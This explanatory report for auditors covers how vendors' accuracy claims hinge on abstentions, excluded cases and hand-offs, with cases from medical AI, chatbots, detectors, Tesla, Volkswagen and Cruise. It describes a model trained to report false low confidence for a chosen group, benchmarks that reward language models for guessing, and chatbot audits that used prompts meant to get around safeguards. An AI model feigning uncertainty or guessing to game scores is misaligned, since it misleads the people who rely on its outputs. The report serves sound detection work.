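A company can also manipulate the confidence score. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows that a model can be trained to report low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting the right answer. A lender could use this to mark certain applicants as "uncertain" and send them through a long review instead of rejecting them openly. The training pushes the model's probabilities for that group toward an even split while keeping the correct answer slightly ahead. With three possible answers, the model might give 40% to the correct one and 30% to each of the others, so an accuracy test would not detect the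 manipulation.

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy can reveal artificial doubt. If the model states 40% confidence for a group of applicants but is right about 95% of them, its doubt is artificial or at least badly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues run this check on a reference dataset and add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method used here to show that the scores came from the company's actual model without revealing the model. The check works only if the reference dataset includes enough people from the affected group, and poor calibration can also have innocent causes.

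### Does counting abstentions reward guessing?

Some researchers object to scoring methods that penalize abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can then raise a score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

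The vendor of the program in the example would have the same incentive if a regulator counted abstentions as errors. The program answered 760 of 1,000 scans correctly, so its accuracy would be 76%. If the vendor removed the option to abstain, accuracy would rise to 88%, but the number of wrong answers sent to doctors would triple from 40 to 120.

The full-coverage error rate is 12% whether or not the program abstains, so it does not directly create this incentive. But the vendor also gets no credit for abstaining on the right cases, because a buyer who looked only at that rate could not tell a program that declined its 200 hardest scans from one that guessed on them.

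*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) demonstrates the problem with SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the test, first with the plain question and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Answered-only error rate |
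|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

In the first round, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When neither model could abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, about nine in ten of the extra answers it gave were wrong, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

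The answered-only rate would mislead a buyer in the other direction. It makes GPT-5-mini look much more knowledgeable than o4-mini, although both have similarly low accuracy on this material when forced to answer.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If an error costs *L* points, a correct answer earns one and an abstention earns none, answering pays only when the probability of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 sets that threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 4 sets it at 80%. The program in the example would score as follows:

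| Scoring rule | With 200 abstentions | Answering everything |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for errors | 760 | 880 |
| 1 point off per error | 720 | 760 |
| 4 points off per error | 600 | 400 |

The product withheld 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so abstaining raises its score only if the penalty for an error is more than 1.5 points. The penalty should depend on how much harm an error does, and a vendor and a patient may disagree about how much that is. An auditor should therefore avoid building one penalty into a single headline score.

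### How language-model benchmarks score abstention

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks featured on influential leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its grading instructions such a reply could still score below an answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for abstaining in four older benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

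Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration does not measure false statements. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have perfect calibration.

Some newer tests penalize errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It reports both plain accuracy and a score that subtracts four points for each wrong answer. The test does not give the products the scoring rule, so it measures how often they abstain as shipped, which is what an auditor needs to know.

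Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. In early 2026 they tested this approach on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a simple safeguard that made each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so GPT-5 would have scored lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models without the safeguard scored worse than if they had never answered.

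A model may not follow a confidence threshold stated in its prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt told them to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 points. Larger models may do better, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds.

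One line in a prompt can greatly change a product's coverage, so the vendor should have to disclose the full prompt behind its figures and use the same one in the product. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers.

Testers also have to decide what counts as an abstention. Moon found that a language-model grader matched checked human labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies, compared with 83.8% for a simple rule based largely on matching phrases. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of AI agents that should sometimes refuse to act, counts silently doing nothing as a failure because the user gets no explanation. This happened in 17.8% of the runs where abstaining was right. Giving those runs full credit would raise one model's main score by 24.1 points and noticeably change the ranking of the 17 models.

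### Reporting the fallback

A better answer to the objection about guessing is to report errors, abstentions and fallback outcomes separately. The fallback is whatever happens after the product declines to answer. In the example, a doctor reads the scan.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program answered | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Program abstained and a doctor answered | 180 | 20 | 200 |
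| **All cases** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Withheld predictions, for the same 200 scans | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Patients received a wrong result in 6% of cases, half the full-coverage rate of 12%. Reporting both rates gives the program credit for passing on scans that doctors read better, and prevents the vendor from hiding how the program would have done alone. A hospital with enough doctors may care most about the 6% rate, while one that plans to use the program overnight without a doctor needs to know the 12% rate. The report should also state how long the fallback took, because a correct reading that arrives too late can still harm the patient.

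Some declined cases have no right answer, such as a scan of the wrong body part. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the 2025 paper, makes the same point about inherently unanswerable questions. Forcing an answer in such cases would count sensible refusals as errors. The auditor should list these cases separately and have someone independent of the vendor decide which ones qualify, since every case moved to that list lowers the full-coverage rate.

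Separate reporting also shows when a vendor changes its confidence threshold. If the vendor raised the minimum confidence from 80% to 95%, its advertised error rate would fall from 5% to 2%, but the table would show that doctors had to read 400 scans instead of 200.

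## Checking accuracy claims for medical, detection and chatbot products

Medical researchers have argued about how to count unreadable test results since at least the 1980s. The rules they developed also work for AI products that return "uncertain".

### Unreadable scans

The usual accuracy table for a medical test has two rows, for positive and negative results, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease. It has no place for a scan that nobody could read, so researchers often leave such scans out. A 3-by-2 table adds a row for them. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients whose scans went through the diagnostic program in the earlier example had the disease:

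| Program's result | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 108 | 28 |
| Uncertain | 80 | 120 |
| Negative | 12 | 652 |
| **All** | 200 | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. Both depend on what happens to the middle row:

| How uncertain results count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
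|---|---|---|
| Left out | 108 / 120 = 90% | 652 / 680 = 95.9% |
| As positive | 188 / 200 = 94% | 652 / 800 = 81.5% |
| As negative | 108 / 200 = 54% | 772 / 800 = 96.5% |
| As wrong (intention to diagnose) | 108 / 200 = 54% | 652 / 800 = 81.5% |

The "intention to diagnose" rule in the last row counts an uncertain result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends using this rule and also reporting the uncertain results separately. It warns that leaving them out can limit a study to unrepresentative extremes.

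The rule gives the program an overall error rate of 24%, the worst case calculated earlier, although its error rate at full coverage was only 12%. Used alone, the rule also rewards guessing. If a hospital sends every patient with an uncertain scan for another test, counting those scans as positive reflects what happens more closely.

In *Use of 3x2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach* (2012), Schuetz and colleagues proposed the approach for coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed heart arteries on which calcium deposits can make parts of an artery unreadable. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* later reanalyzed the same 26 studies. The intention-to-diagnose rule gave lower accuracy than leaving the unreadable scans out, but a new statistical model gave results close to those from leaving them out. Such a model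 has to infer what the unreadable scans would have shown, and if it assumes that they resemble the readable ones, it will produce a similar answer.

The difference can be large. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a 2025 study of candidates for a heart-valve replacement, 78 of 285 arteries were unreadable. The researchers published their results both ways:

| | Unreadable arteries left out | Unreadable arteries included |
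|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 87% | 66% |
| Positive results that were right | 56% | 27% |
| Negative results that were right | 95% | 95% |

These percentages are consistent with counting all 78 unreadable arteries as narrowed when only about 8 of them were. Counting all 78 as wrong would have lowered the accuracy slightly more, to about 63%.

Restoring excluded cases sometimes changes accuracy figures only slightly. *Non-invasive estimation of coronary resistance and compliance*, a 2026 study of a heart test called Coronyzer, reports results with and without six patients who did not meet its entry criteria. Adding them back lowered sensitivity from 81.6% to 81.4% and specificity from 89.3% to 87.7%. But the six were only 6% of the patients, and the test had produced a result for each of them.

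Under STARD, a reporting guideline that medical journals rely on, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results but may choose the rule themselves. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* gives the example of an appendicitis study in which researchers counted an indeterminate result as negative if the patient had the disease.

In the United States, the main guidance for companies is still the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which advises them not to discard equivocal results when calculating a test's accuracy. The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has an appendix on validating the performance of AI devices, but it is not yet in effect, and the final version is on the lower-priority "B-list" of the agency's guidance agenda.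 An auditor should therefore ask the vendor for the full 3-by-2 table, from which anyone can calculate all four versions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which makes hospital records software, offers a model meant to warn clinicians before a patient develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model estimates each patient's risk every 20 minutes. It does not abstain, but clinicians may act before it warns them, much as a driver may brake before an automated car does. An alert adds little once a doctor has ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

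In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues applied a timing test to 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 in which sepsis occurred. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. A score of 6 or more out of 100 set off an alert there.

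| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until then or the first sign of treatment, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At the earliest cut-off, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the share among all patients. Of the sepsis cases that the model flagged by discharge, about three-quarters first reached the alert threshold after a clinician had begun to act or the patient had met the criteria.

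A late cut-off makes a product look better by counting successes that follow a human's intervention, while a short attribution window does so by excluding failures that follow one. In both cases, an auditor can recalculate the result for a range of cut-offs to see where it changes.

Researchers usually count predictions up to the time a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. That cutoff was too late here, because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases a clinician had already ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids by then. The AUROC was 0.61 using only predictions made before an order for fluids, and 0.53 using only those made before an order for blood cultures. Clinicians may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

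Some of the drop arose simply because the model had less data at the earlier cut-off. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues compared Epic's model with a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Moving from the second cut-off to the third lowered the simple model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, while Epic's fell by 0.15. More than half of Epic's drop could therefore come from having to predict earlier with less data, though this would not make the early alerts more useful.

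The test also treats an order as a sign that the clinician suspected sepsis. Some orders probably had other purposes, which would make the earliest cut-off too strict. The data come from one hospital, and doctors still disagree about how to define sepsis.

The Becker's article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally". Epic replied that several organizations had studied the same model in other workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Better outcomes wouldn't show that the model detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it, because an alert might still speed up treatment after a doctor has ordered a test. Becker's also mistakenly reported the AUROC of 0.62 as an accuracy of 62%, but AUROC is not the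 share of predictions that were right.

### Detectors of AI-written text

An AI-text detector can skip texts that are too short to judge, and it can hide low scores, for example by showing a dash instead of "12% AI". Either choice can lower the advertised false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector flags.

Suppose a school submits 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. The detector does not score 2,000 of them because they are too short. Of the other 8,000, it gives 7,200 a score of zero, 720 a score from 1% to 19%, and 80 a score of 20% or more. If it had to score the short essays, it would give 100 of them a score of 20% or more.

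| What counts as a false positive | False positives | Essays counted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score above zero | 800 | 8,000 | 10% |
| A score of 20% or more | 80 | 8,000 | 1% |
| The same, with declined essays counted as cleared | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| The same, with declined essays judged as well | 180 | 10,000 | 1.8% |

Hiding low scores is reasonable if it prevents teachers from accusing students on weak evidence. But the detector will then also miss AI-written essays with low scores, so the vendor should apply the same threshold when it reports how many AI-written essays it catches. Otherwise, the vendor could advertise its false positive rate at a 20% threshold and its detection rate at a 1% threshold, a combination that no customer would experience.

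Even when a detector's false-positive rate is 1%, more than 1% of its accusations can be wrong. If the school also submitted 400 AI-written essays and the detector flagged 320 of them, it would flag 400 essays in total. Students would have written 80 of those themselves, so 20% of the accusations would be wrong.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a deceptive advertising case against Workado over the accuracy of its AI-text detector. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado advertised that the detector was more than 98% accurate across all types of text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was built to classify only academic writing, although Workado's customers submitted marketing content. In tests on non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time.

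This problem is like testing a car only on easy roads. The FTC did not allege that Workado had hidden low scores or dropped texts that the detector declined to classify. Someone testing the product on academic essays could have missed the problem even if they counted every essay, so an auditor should draw test cases from what customers submit.

The FTC later finalized the order by a 3-0 vote. Workado may not advertise a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. The proposed order also required the company to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, which would give an outside auditor a starting point.

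### Chatbots that stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims about the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of responses declining to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links both changes to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites.

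The remaining responses debunked the false claim, so their share can be calculated by subtraction. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) adds results for July 2025 and uses a "fail rate" that counts both false answers and non-responses:

| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |
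| Answered-only error rate | 26% | 21% | 35% |
| Fail rate | 49% | 25% | 35% |

Between the two Augusts, false answers nearly doubled and the error rate among answered questions rose by about a third, but debunks also rose and the fail rate improved. Both a vendor advertising the lower fail rate and a critic citing the near doubling of false answers would be telling the truth. Which figure matters more depends on how much worse a false answer is for a reader than no answer.

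The comparison also depends on the month, since the fail rate was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. NewsGuard tested ten false claims, each with a neutral question, a leading question and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Ten chatbots therefore gave 300 responses, but on only ten topics, so a few difficult topics could change the result considerably. Because a third of the prompts were malicious, the figures also do not show how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. By January 2026, the rate of false claims was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

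Sometimes declining is the right response. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, tested whether voice assistants would produce audio of false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. This test counts a refusal as a success, whereas NewsGuard's regular fail rate counts a non-response as a failure. An assistant that refused every request would also get a perfect score, so an auditor should include true claims and check that the assistant will read them aloud.

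In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a test that also covered the AI summaries at the top of search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. This result isn't directly comparable with those of NewsGuard's own audits, because NPR used no malicious prompts and scored the answers differently.

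To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. If an answer did only some of these, NPR labeled it "muddled" and counted it as a failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story to a French magazine and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the numbers. Google objected that many of the responses marked as failures provided useful context and links. An auditor can address such disputes by publishing the muddled answers as a separate category.

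Coverage also differed between the search engines, with Google showing an AI summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half. Google's summaries mostly debunked the false stories, while Bing's mostly failed to. When no summary appears, the user still sees ordinary links, so the fallback matters, as it does for a medical scan. NPR found that search links challenged the false stories more often than AI summaries did, but less often than chatbots did.

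After NPR shared some of the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them. This may have helped users, but it would distort a repeat of the test. Suppose Bing had displayed 14 summaries and eight had failed. If it stopped showing those eight and nothing else changed, an auditor repeating the test would find six summaries and no failures, although Bing would be no better at answering. Auditors should keep some questions secret for the next round and report coverage both times.

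### Customer-service resolution rates

Companies that sell customer-service chatbots often advertise a resolution rate, the share of chats in which the chatbot solved the problem. The figure depends on how the company counts customers who leave without saying whether they got help and those the chatbot passes to staff.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 chats. In 400, the customer confirms that the problem is solved, and in 50 the customer says it is not. Another 300 customers leave without saying, and the chatbot passes the remaining 250 to staff.

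| Definition of the resolution rate | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, out of all chats | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Confirmed or abandoned, out of all chats | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Confirmed, out of chats in which the customer gave a verdict | 400 / 450 | 89% |
| Confirmed or abandoned, out of chats not passed to staff | 700 / 750 | 93% |

An auditor can find out what happened in the abandoned chats by contacting a random sample of those customers and checking whether they called or wrote again within a week. If 60 out of 100 had solved their problem with the chatbot's help, about 180 of the 300 probably did, which gives a resolution rate of 58%. Customers who cannot be reached should count as unknown, since those who gave up in frustration may be the least likely to reply.

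Treating abandoned chats as resolved also rewards a company for making its staff hard to reach. If it hid the button for talking to a person and 100 of the 250 customers gave up instead, the second rate in the table would rise from 70% to 80%, even though fewer people had received help. The auditor should check whether abandoned chats increased when transfers to staff fell.

### Consumer-protection cases

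Misleading accuracy figures can violate consumer-protection law, but neither the Workado case nor the other two settlements described here depended on cases being excluded from the figures. The closest is a settlement that the Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records.

According to the law firm Troutman (2024), Pieces had advertised rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations (false or misleading output) below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The state alleged that these claims may have been false or misleading. In the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any such metric it advertises. It denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it earlier.

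An auditor would first ask what the 100,000 refers to, because a rate per summary and a rate per sentence are very different. If it means summaries, the company would need to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* gives a total of more than 5.4 million summaries, so the company had enough to do this check.

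The auditor would also ask whether errors were counted before or after people corrected the summaries. In an earlier announcement, Pieces Technologies claimed a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1% and partly credited human supervision for keeping it low. If reviewers fixed errors before anyone counted them, the rate applies to the software and its reviewers together, just as a Level 2 crash rate applies to a car and its driver. Public accounts of the settlement do not show when the errors were counted.

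In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms it had accused of deceiving customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000. The case concerned what the service did, not how the firms calculated an error rate.

The FTC also proposed a policy statement that summer on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The proposal mainly concerns companies that change a model's output to comply with state laws, a practice the agency warned could deceive consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government should not decide what is true and urge the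 agency to focus on protecting consumers.

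## Telling deliberate gaming from ordinary design

An omission in a vendor's figures does not prove that anyone meant to mislead. Hand-offs in the last second before a crash have attracted the most suspicion, but they have several innocent explanations.

### Why a system may hand off late

The system may lose track of the lane, or the car may lose traction. In 53 of the crashes that NHTSA analyzed in detail, a Tesla using automatic steering lost traction, for example on a wet road. The car generally left its lane almost as soon as the lane centering failed. The hand-off came close to the crash because both had the same cause.

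A driver who looks up late and brakes will usually switch the system off, and automatic emergency braking can also take over from it. Koopman explained in 2022 that engineers normally design functions such as cruise control to shut off just before a crash.

In all these cases, the danger triggers the hand-off, so auditors should expect short lead times from honest systems as well as gamed ones. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion of gaming and expects to find last-second hand-offs in 95% of gamed systems and 90% of honest ones. Finding them raises the suspicion only to 10.5%. Finding a type of internal memo expected in 30% of gamed systems and 1% of honest ones would raise it from 10% to 77%.

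### The claim that systems switch off to escape blame

Streetsblog USA reported that some advocates saw the late shut-offs as Tesla's attempt to evade liability. The shut-offs should not have kept crashes out of the statistics, because Tesla and NHTSA both count crashes in which the system shut off during the last second before impact. Tesla wrote in its 2020 impact report that it used the five-second rule to keep its statistics "conservative". Its more recent method explicitly covers cases in which "the system aborts on its own shortly before impact", according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*.

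The dates of the crashes also weaken the claim. Twelve of the 16 crashes on NHTSA's list happened before the agency issued its Standing General Order in June 2021, so Tesla cannot have designed the software in those cars to get around the order. Streetsblog USA described a widespread belief that NHTSA asked for reports of crashes after a hand-off because systems often shut off just before impact.

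A late hand-off could still help a company outside the statistics, because the company could truthfully tell reporters, police or a jury that the system was off at impact. In a filmed test by the YouTuber Mark Rober, a Tesla on Autopilot drove at a fake wall painted to look like the road ahead. Some Tesla fans argued that Autopilot had not been active, but Electrek reported that it had been and that it disengaged less than a second before the crash. Auditors should therefore compare a vendor's press statements and court filings with its crash count. If a vendor counts a crash as assisted but tells the public only that the system was "not engaged", the vendor benefits from the late hand-off even if nobody designed the hand-off to do that.

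### Five tests of intent

| Test | Points toward gaming | Points toward ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| Compare lead times before and after a change in the counting rule or software | Hand-offs move to just outside the window | Lead times stay the same, or change because of an unrelated improvement |
| Compare similar systems from other makers | Only this system hands off late in the same situation | Other systems do the same |
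| Read internal documents | Staff discuss how hand-off timing affects the published rate | Staff discuss hazards, sensor limits or false alarms |
| Repeat the situation on a test track | The system hands off at a set time before impact, with no fault or driver input | The timing depends on visibility, faults or the driver's braking |
| Look for a safety function | The hand-off does nothing to prevent or soften the crash | The hand-off lets the car brake harder or gives the driver useful control |

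No single result is conclusive. Suppose a vendor adopts a five-second window and then updates its software. In cars with the update, the share of crashes with lead times of five to seven seconds rises from 6 in 100 to 20 in 100, while in similar cars without it, the share stays at 6 in 100. Chance would produce a rise that large less than 1% of the time, and a change in weather or traffic would probably have affected both groups of cars.

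The update might still have had a good purpose. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention. More attentive drivers should take over earlier, which would lengthen lead times even if Tesla wasn't trying to improve its statistics. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on the 16 Autopilot crashes, because NHTSA published only their average lead time and just four happened after the order.

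Comparing a vendor with other makers can show whether it had an alternative. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system allowed to operate in a wide range of conditions. NHTSA treated this combination, and the way automatic steering switched off when drivers steered, as safety problems, and did not suggest that Tesla had chosen either to improve a statistic. It published no comparison of the makers' lead times. If all makers' systems behaved alike, that would only partly clear a vendor, because companies reporting under the same rule have the same incentive to game it.

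Internal documents are the most direct evidence. An auditor with legal powers should ask for the design requirements behind the hand-off, the reasons engineers recorded for changing it, and drafts of the safety report. A vendor that calculated its crash rate under several windows and published only the lowest result would have trouble defending the choice as technical. Koopman calls Tesla's five-second window "an intentional choice" that removes some crashes. But Tesla has given a reason for the window, and could have chosen it deliberately without meaning to mislead.

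Testimony from staff can help if it addresses whether the company meant to improve its statistics. Reuters interviewed nine people who used to label driving videos for Tesla and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Two of the labelers described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the system had not recognized pedestrians. A veteran engineer who had reviewed Tesla's crash data for years called the safety claims "bullshit". These accounts cast doubt on the system and the published figures, but none of them suggests that anyone timed hand-offs to improve the crash rate.

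Rober's test suggests that Autopilot's late hand-offs can recur under staged conditions, but one run can't establish why. A better test would repeat the approach at several speeds, with a soft target and a driver who doesn't touch the controls. If the system always disengaged 50 feet from the target, it would do so 1.1 seconds before impact at 30 mph and 0.6 seconds before at 60 mph, which would suggest a limit in the sensors at close range. A constant 0.8 seconds at every speed would suggest that engineers had programmed a time limit. They might have done so for safety, so the auditor would also need to check what the car does in those 0.8 seconds.

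Braking at eight-tenths of the acceleration of gravity for 0.8 seconds would take about 14 mph off the impact speed. A hand-off that allows that braking serves a purpose, but it does little good if the car just coasts, because 0.8 seconds is too short for most drivers to take over. Tesla describes a more useful sequence for drivers who ignore Full Self-Driving's warnings for too long, in which the car tells them to take over immediately and slows to a stop if they do not respond.

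On the public evidence, ordinary design is the better explanation for Autopilot's late hand-offs. Tesla's cause codes and design documents could change that assessment.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen designed software to defeat an emissions test. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for the US market. The people running the project realized they could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough customers. Engineers then wrote software that recognized the standard emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000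 cars with such software in the United States.

The inputs to Volkswagen's software were strong evidence of its purpose. They included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure. In a notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". A feature meant to protect the engine would not have needed to match the test so closely.

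The cars passed the official test, so repeating it would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University instead measured emissions on the road, and in March 2014 they published large differences from the laboratory results. Their measurements proved a discrepancy but not its cause. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent technical explanations, while California's air regulator asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars itself.

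The evidence of intent came from inside the company. Prosecutors said that staff disagreed about the project at a meeting and that a manager approved it knowing the cars could pass only with the software. In 2012, engineers explained the software to two senior managers, who encouraged them to keep concealing it. Two years later, engineers made the software better at recognizing the test by having it check the steering wheel's angle. Volkswagen presented that update to regulators and customers as a fix for durability and emissions problems.

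Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felony counts in March 2017, and the court accepted a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The company also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

In September 2015, a week after its first violation notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for software that detects emissions tests to its compliance checks, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Auditors of driver assistance can similarly make small changes to a published test, such as moving the target or altering the approach speed, and compare the hand-offs with those on public roads. NHTSA's published findings on Autopilot contain no sign that it detects tests.

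### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, got into trouble for leaving information out of its reports on one crash. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The vehicle did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

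The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that, in a video call with NHTSA the following morning, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day but did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash. It disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

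Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the evidence it had reviewed "does not establish" that leaders or employees had sought to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who briefed regulators. According to excerpts from the firm's report published by Luu, internet problems interrupted the video in three meetings, and Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting media reports that their car had caused the accident. In its own summary, Cruise acknowledges the finding that its staff did not point out the dragging aloud in these briefings.

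Three authorities imposed penalties:

- **NHTSA** obtained a civil penalty of $1.5 million, as reported by Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. Cruise also had to submit a corrective action plan. It maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith.
- **Federal prosecutors** obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024. Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.
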